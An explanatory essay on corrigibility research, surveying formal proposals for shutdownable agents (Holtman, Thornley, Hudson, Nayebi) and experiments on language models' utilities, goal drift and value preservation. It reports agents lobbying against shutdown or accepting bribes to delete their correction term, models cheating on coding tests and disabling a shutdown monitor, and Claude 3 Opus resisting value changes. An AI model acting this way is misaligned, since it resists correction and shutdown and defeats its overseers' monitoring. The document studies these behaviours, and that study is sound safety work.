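Soares and colleagues modelled an agent whose utility function lies outside the world, where nothing can damage it. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Koen Holtman puts the function inside a simulated world. This gives the agent a reason to protect the function, including the part that makes the agent respond to the shutdown button.

Holtman's agent runs a car factory. Each petrol car earns it a reward of 2 until people press a button to end petrol production, and −2 after that. Each electric car always earns 1. People will press the button after six steps, but the agent can give up one car in ten to lobby for a delay. Without a correction term, it lobbies in every simulation where lobbying has any effect. Holtman's correction term is the value of continuing under the old rewards minus the value of continuing under the new ones, calculated when people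 press the button. With this term, the agent builds petrol cars for six steps, switches to electric cars and never lobbies.

The agent still plans as if nobody will press the button. In one run, it halts production to install a better petrol line just before the button press, and then never uses the line. It also won't give up a single car to prevent a breakdown that it foresees on the electric line. Holtman fixes this with a penalty of 10,000 whenever the agent couldn't reach a minimum score after a press.

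The agent doesn't always preserve its reward function. In one set of simulations, a character called the Bribal Cat offers it finished petrol cars if it deletes the correction term. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six, and then starts lobbying. The theorem on realistic agents doesn't apply here, because the agent can't take the cars without modifying itself. When Holtman adds a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function, the agent refuses until it is offered 5,006 cars. A very large penalty has drawbacks, since the agent might spend heavily on protection from meteorites or pay off anyone who threatened to tamper with it.

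Like utility indifference, the design drops the premise that the agent judges what happens after a press by the goal it had before the press. But all four premises still hold for the combined reward function, so the agent guards it. This would also hinder an engineer who wanted to fix a mistake in that function with a change the button doesn't provide for. Holtman's proof also assumes that the agent always has a best action that leaves its reward function alone, so it doesn't cover the Cat.

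### Thornley's incomplete preferences

According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Elliott Thornley proved in 2024 that agents meeting six conditions, including transitivity, will prevent shutdown if they prefer what they expect from staying on, and cause it if they prefer what they expect from shutting down. An agent with no preference between the two would have no reason to prevent or cause shutdown.

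Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of events in which shutdown happens at the same time. Such an agent prefers making five paperclips before a Tuesday shutdown to making four, but has no preference between five before a Tuesday shutdown and nine before a Wednesday one. It would still have no preference if either option improved slightly, whereas an indifferent agent would then prefer the improved option. The agent's preferences therefore violate completeness.

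Suppose a paperclip maker can allow shutdown or spend one paperclip on resisting it:

| | Paperclips if shut down early | Paperclips if shut down late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximiser resists shutdown. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each length of time it might run, and it allows shutdown because doing so gives it an extra paperclip in each case. The proof assumes that a competent agent won't give anything up to shift probability between outcomes it has no preference among. For example, someone who likes every flavour on an ice cream shop's prize wheel equally has no reason to bribe the seller to bias the spin.

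The agent must also be able to make long-term plans. Thornley shows that under further conditions it adds up the utilities for each length of time it might run and ignores how likely each length is. Suppose it can earn $1 today, or nothing today and $3 tomorrow if it is still running. The first option scores 1 + 1 = 2 and the second scores 0 + 3 = 3, so it chooses the second. Hudson objects that the agent then treats tiny chances of surviving a shutdown command as if they were guaranteed. With a one in a thousand chance of running tomorrow, it would still choose the second option, which has an expected return of $0.003 instead of $1.

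Thornley discusses a case in which the agent may resist because, if it survives, it may conclude that it is powerful enough to make 10 paperclips instead of 2. Resisting then scores 0 + 10, and not resisting scores 1 + 3. Thornley answers that surviving after very little effort would be even better evidence of power, so the agent would choose the weakest resistance available. In Thornley's example, this raises its chance of survival only from 0.1 to 0.1001. The reply depends on the agent having such a weak option.

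Researchers also disagree about whether incomplete preferences make an agent exploitable. Such an agent might swap five paperclips by Tuesday for nine by Wednesday, and then swap those for four by Tuesday. John Wentworth and David Lorell argued that agents with incomplete preferences play strategies that are plainly worse than others available to them. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* offers theorems against this claim. The agent could, for instance, refuse anything worse than an option it has already given up. But commenters on *What's hard about the shutdown problem* discuss "trammelling", in which an agent's earlier choices in effect complete its preferences. An agent that had settled on a plan with a late shutdown might then defend that plan.

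Thornley's design drops the premise that an agent judges possible futures by its present goals, but only when comparing futures of different lengths. If engineers changed a machine's goal from making paperclips to making thumbtacks and left it running, the futures with and without the change could last equally long, and the machine would prefer the one with more paperclips. The proposal therefore handles shutdown better than changes to the agent's goals, unless designers can make the agent treat such a change as the end of its run.

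*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines value learning with incomplete preferences. In its model, a person signals preferences over acts that each carry an instruction to shut down or continue, and the robot can block or cause its own shutdown. One requirement is that preferences about the task and preferences about shutdown not depend on each other.

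### Proofs of corrigibility in 2025 and 2026

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) proposes making shutdown the agent's goal. All four premises can then be true, but preserving the goal no longer means staying on. Because the agent has a reason to press its own shutdown button, designers put the button outside an inner box that is easier to escape than the outer one. An AI that was becoming dangerous would escape the inner box first and switch itself off, which would warn people. The paper sketches a theorem and lists the assumptions it would need, including that the AI's abilities don't jump suddenly. Even if those assumptions hold, people might ignore the warning and continue.

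Hudson's method can transform nearly any goal into a corrigible one. The designers first let the agent refuse corrections at no cost. They then reward each action, as soon as the agent picks it, with its predicted long-run value *if the agent refused*, and add a small bonus for accepting. Finally, they make the agent care about nothing beyond this immediate reward. Suppose a robot earns 10 for reaching a target, a tile on the way triggers a shutdown request half the time, and a detour to disable the tile costs 2. With a bonus of 0.1, its options are:

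| Plan | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight, refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight, accept requests | 5 | 10.1 |
| Disable the tile, refuse requests | 8 | 8 |
| Disable the tile, accept requests | 8 | 8.1 |

The robot goes straight to the target and accepts any request. The premise that an agent judges possible futures by its present goals doesn't apply to it, because the future affects its reward only through a prediction, and it has already received that reward. Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible and performs as well as the original until a request arrives. The proof doesn't rule out that the agent could block requests without reducing its reward. To make the agent's creations corrigible too, designers need to know which of its actions would produce incorrigible ones.

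In Hudson's grid-world version of this task, the transformed agent usually behaved as intended, while agents trained in standard ways almost never did. Hudson also gave three language models coding tests that they could pass only by cheating, and warned them that a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning showed that they intended to cheat. Models that had the goal of passing the tests disabled the monitor 73% of the time when they could. When the prompt described the transformed goal, they disabled it 1% of the time, though they cheated just as often. This shows that the models can follow a described goal, which is easier than acquiring the goal through training.

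In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) gives an assistant five utility functions, weighted so that each safety aim outranks the task. In order, they reward waiting for a person's approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. Suppose the task is worth between −10 and 10, and the weights are 43, 23, 22, 21 and 1. Acting without approval changes the first score from 1 to −1, which loses 86 after weighting. The most the assistant could gain from truthfulness, caution and the task is 44 + 21 + 20 = 85, so it waits. The assistant doesn't protect its task goal because it has an overriding desire to leave decisions to people. This nearly abandons the premise that an agent has no overriding desire about its own goals.

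For a single decision, Nayebi proves that the best policy is corrigible, and that small errors in the learned functions cause only a small chance of failure. The theorem for many decisions is much weaker. With a discount factor of γ, it requires every safety margin to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times a total that includes all four safety weights. One of those margins is smaller than the smallest safety weight, so it is less than a quarter of the total. The condition can therefore hold only if γ is below one ninth, so the assistant must prefer one point now to nine points at the next step. The upper bound on the chance of failure also grows by a factor of 1/γ with every step. If γ is 0.1, the bound contains a factor of more than a billion after ten steps, so it guarantees almost nothing unless the errors are extremely small.

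Nayebi also considers an attacker who rewrites the assistant. No program can decide, for every possible rewritten agent, whether it will ever violate corrigibility, because such a program could also decide whether any given computer program will eventually stop, which Alan Turing proved impossible. Inspectors can efficiently check an agent's behaviour over a limited number of steps, but an agent that passes may still misbehave on the next step.

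## What experiments on language models show about goal stability

Designers of corrigible agents usually assume they can write or choose the agent's utility function, but nobody writes one for a language model. Developers train a neural network to predict text, then train it further to behave as a helpful assistant, and any goals it has come from that training. We need to know whether such a system has stable goals before asking whether it would protect them.

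### Whether training produces a fixed goal

Much writing about advanced AI assumes that a capable system will use planning and knowledge to pursue a single, unchanging goal. Sceptics point out that people's goals shift over the years, often with their consent, yet humans became far more capable than other apes. The argument for goal preservation doesn't resolve this objection, because it assumes an agent that already has a goal and doesn't explain why training would produce such an agent.

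One reply is that unstable goals tend to become stable. Imagine that Alice turns into a werewolf at every full moon. Human-Alice switches a machine on, werewolf-Alice switches it off, and each wastes effort undoing the other's work. Either would gain by chaining up the other, and both might gain from a lasting compromise. Similarly, if a system's goals change from hour to hour, a stable goal can be better by the standards of each temporary goal, even if each would be best served by becoming the permanent one. But this assumes that human-Alice cares what happens to the machine at full moon. She has no reason to restrain werewolf-Alice if she only wants to satisfy whatever desires she has at the time.

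Supporters of shard theory hold that training strengthens whatever computations led to success in a particular situation, and that these computations, or "shards", become active again in similar situations. A model might learn to be cautious about medicine and bold in games. Because each shard's influence depends on context, no fixed utility function over states of the world would describe the system well, although a 0/1 function over whole histories would still fit. Supporters add that such a system would refuse to turn itself into an expected utility maximiser, because it would lose most of what it now values. Critics reply that shards that work together will achieve more than shards that work against each other, and so will gradually gain control of the system. That reply is weaker if context also determines which shards work together.

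Others expect machines to have a utility function, but a learned one. Suppose an engineer tries to write a function that counts paperclips. If the function scores what the machine's cameras see, the machine loses utility whenever it looks away from its paperclips. If the function scores the machine's internal model of the world, it may stop working when that model changes, as it did for the robot in the corridor. A chess programmer can write down what counts as a win, but for most tasks the machine will have to learn its utility function from examples. New examples could then correct the function, and strange experiences could corrupt it, although a realistic agent would still have a reason to avoid learning things that would change its goals.

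If a model has one fixed goal, the same utility function should fit its choices in every setting, but if its values depend on context, a function that fits its choices in one setting should often fail in another.

### Fitting a utility function to models' choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. The models could answer only "A" or "B", and the researchers presented the options in both orders. They then fitted a utility to each outcome x, with a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x) to allow for inconsistent answers. The predicted probability that a model chooses x over y is

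Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number. If the means are 1 and 0 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

Larger models fitted this pattern better. Choosing by coin toss would produce circular preferences in a quarter of all triples of outcomes, but in the largest models the rate was below 1%. Larger models also gave lotteries utilities closer to the expected utilities of the prizes. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

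Part of the fit is automatic. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) concerns choices that a model makes with a single token, which is a word or part of a word. The model gives each possible answer a score. With scores of a and b, it chooses the first with probability

eᵃ/(eᵃ + eᵇ).

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* points out that this formula is exactly equivalent to the one economists use for a person with utilities a and b whose choices include some random noise. Any language model therefore has an as-if utility function for any single question of this kind, however its developers trained it. The low rate of circular preferences is more informative, because the formula doesn't require a model to rank the kayak consistently across different questions.

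Mazeika and his colleagues also looked for something closer to an explicit utility function. They trained a simple formula to predict each outcome's utility from the network's internal activity, and in larger models it did nearly as well as the utilities they had fitted directly. They conclude that the network represents utilities, though a network can contain information without using it to choose. A stronger test would be to alter the relevant activity and check whether the model's choices changed to match.

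Developers can change the measured utilities through training. The same researchers trained a small model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which raised its agreement with the assembly from 73.2% to 90.6%. The model had no opportunity to accept or refuse the change, so the experiment doesn't show which it would have done.

In one fitted ranking, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, seemed to value one Japanese life as much as roughly ten American lives. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison for 11 countries with a five-point scale that included "No preference", and GPT-4o chose that answer every time. When the researchers removed the neutral option, a ranking of countries reappeared. Forcing a choice can therefore make a slight leaning or an arbitrary habit look like a value. But the neutral answer isn't necessarily more revealing, because the model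 may have just learned that it is the acceptable answer.

Context also affects models' choices in ways that a simple utility function wouldn't predict. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), models chose a premium option 248% more often when the purchase was described as a special treat instead of a normal purchase. They chose it 36% more often when paying with a gift card instead of a current account, although the card buys the same goods. Shard theory predicts effects like these, but so does the hypothesis that models imitate human writing, since people also treat gift cards differently from other money.

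Models' numerical judgements can be inconsistent too. If someone would pay $12 for a mug and $8 for a pen, they should value the mug at $4 more than the pen in a swap. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested models on such questions and concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarise their answers. Because the models were estimating what a person would want, the result casts more doubt on their use as advisers than on whether they have goals of their own.

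### Whether measured preferences affect what models do

A model's choice between a kayak and less poverty is only hypothetical, so Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. The models chose the shorter version of a job more often when it was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. They also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The measured effect corresponds to choosing such a question over an otherwise similar one only about one time in seven. As in the earlier study, more capable models had stronger preferences and fewer circular ones.

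The researchers doubt that training objectives explain all these preferences, since developers often reward models for doing tedious work. The rest may come from the text that models first learn from, in which people often complain about tedious chores. A model could acquire the same pattern of choices by learning to write like them. Anthropic's system cards, its published reports on its Claude models, contain similar tests, but the tests cover only five qualities of a task, such as its difficulty and urgency.

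Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether a model would work harder to get something it seemed to prefer. They fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and the utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked each model to enter a competition by writing an essay, a grant abstract, an incident report or a translation. If its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other models judged pairs of entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

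| Comparison | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

Offering outcomes the models ranked highly, even saving 1,000 lives, made no detectable difference to the quality of their writing compared with offering nothing. The models had room to improve, since appeals for effort did lead to better writing. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence of desires that motivate a model in other settings.

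An agent might ignore a reward because it doubts that the reward is real. That would explain the first result, but it does not easily explain why harmful outcomes had an effect, since they were just as hypothetical. A trained habit of withholding help from harmful causes would explain both results, even if the model has no utility function that it uses to decide how hard to work. The researchers did not test the most advanced models, and outcomes may affect different kinds of effort differently. In *Value Leakage* (2026), how long models kept working on a task that led to a donation depended on who would receive the money.

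*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) allows that models may choose badly. The models played three games in which a player's own payoff could conflict with fairness, other players' payoffs or the environment. The researchers fitted a utility function together with tendencies to discount the future, plan only one step ahead, repeat earlier actions and choose randomly. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that the data can distinguish selfishness from short-sightedness only because the researchers decided in advance what each would look like.

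Preferences measured with 15 standard tests from economics and psychology did not consistently predict how the models played. However, a description fitted to play in one game did help predict play in the others, which suggests that the models' choices had something in common across games.

Abels and his colleagues also told the models to play 24 different characters, and the fitted preferences broadly matched the assigned characters. This makes role-play a serious explanation for the other results. If one sentence can give a model a different as-if utility function, that function may describe the character the model is playing. A model without such an instruction may still be playing the helpful assistant its developers trained it to play.

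### Goals under pressure

Language models can also follow their instructions less closely over a long task. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. A system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before a conversation, told each model either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. News reports and emails then pushed the model towards the other goal without ordering it to switch.

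The researchers measured drift by comparing each run with one without pressure. A model that would normally put 80% of its budget into suitable shares, but put in only 60% under pressure, would have a drift score of 0.2. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 with a plain instruction to maximise profits, and from 0.25 to 0.37 with one to minimise emissions. Telling the models that the assigned goal was their "one and only goal" greatly reduced drift in both cases.

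In a harder test, the models had to pursue profits for a while as a step towards reducing emissions, and then return to reducing emissions. The aim was to see whether an instrumental goal could displace the goal it was supposed to serve. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds of trading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never put new money into the wrong shares in 240 runs, even after 64 rounds, though it sometimes failed to sell a few it already held. The other models also drifted more by keeping old shares than by buying the wrong new ones.

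One possible cause of the drift was that the original instruction was too far back in the context. Arike and colleagues tested this by replacing the profit-seeking phase with meaningless filler of the same length, and in most cases the model drifted much less. When they instead replaced the model's own earlier replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of replies. They suspect that models copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour, although most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant.

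Newer models drift less in the original test but can inherit drift from other models. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of fund with the goal of maximising profits. Over 30 rounds of pressure, GPT-4o mini drifted, while newer models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Alibaba showed almost no drift. The researchers then had the newer models take over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already steered away from its goal. Several continued in the wrong direction or failed to recover fully. Across versions of this test, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the assigned goal.

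In a second simulation, the models had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones in an emergency room. Patients in critical condition had a 20% chance of dying in each round, and messages urged the models to treat the sickest first. Most of the newer models still followed the instruction. They also recovered more easily from GPT-4o mini's mistakes than they had with the fund, perhaps because sorting a queue is simpler than managing investments.

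It isn't clear that any of this is value drift, meaning an unchosen change in terminal goals. The goals came from instructions, and a model can follow an instruction to reduce emissions without caring about emissions for their own sake. Arike and his colleagues found that pressure worked best when it appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, qualities that developers train models to have. A model that abandons its carbon target to help pensioners may be acting on older and more stable values. The drift scores measure only what a model bought and sold, so they are evidence about its as-if utility function but can't show whether an explicit one changed.

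### Whether models protect the values they have

A model can keep a goal without actively protecting it, just by failing to switch when its instructions change. Menon and colleagues had models pursue profits for 15 rounds, then changed the goal in the system prompt to reducing emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept seeking profits, while a version of Sonnet that reasoned before acting usually switched.

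The argument for goal preservation concerns an agent that foresees a change to its goal and acts to prevent it. The models that carried on could be described as preserving their goal, but they had no warning of the change and may not have noticed that the instruction was different. Reasoning helped Sonnet to switch, which also suggests that it had been copying its earlier behaviour, since an agent protecting a goal would have had little reason to give it up after more thought.

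Mazeika and his colleagues asked models more directly about changes to their values. For pairs of outcomes that a model had already ranked, they described a future in which its preference had reversed. They measured the severity of each reversal as the difference between the two outcomes' utilities, so reversing a preference between outcomes with utilities of 2 and 0.5 had a severity of 1.5. Larger models tended to give lower utilities to futures with more severe reversals.

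This trend is what we would expect if an agent judges possible futures by its present goals. The researchers call it concerning but say that it doesn't show models actively resisting changes to their values. A simpler explanation is that a severe reversal might produce an AI system that prefers an asteroid strike to a fall in poverty, and almost anyone would consider that a bad future, regardless of which system's values had been reversed. Asking the model to rate the same reversal in a different AI system would help to separate the two explanations. Even if the model does especially dislike changes to its own values, that might not affect what it does, since the preferences that Zhou and Ackerman measured had no effect on how well models wrote.

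In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues ran experiments in which, according to Arike and colleagues, language models sometimes tried to prevent changes to their values even though no prompt had told them to. One of these models was Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Arike and his colleagues think this raises the possibility that models have goals of their own, beyond those in their instructions.

The result fits the argument for goal preservation better than the drift experiments do, because the models were responding to a possible change in their values. It supports describing the models as if they had a utility function that gives weight to keeping those values, but it doesn't show that they contain and use an explicit one. Models also learn from a lot of fiction and argument about machines that protect their goals, including the work of Omohundro and Bostrom, so a model might behave this way because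 it has learned how such a machine would act.

Which explanation is right may not matter to a developer whose correction fails, but it matters more for predicting what later models will do. If the behaviour comes from imitating a familiar character, different training text or a different assigned role might remove it. If it comes from planning, it should survive those changes and become more common as models get better at foreseeing what retraining would do to them.
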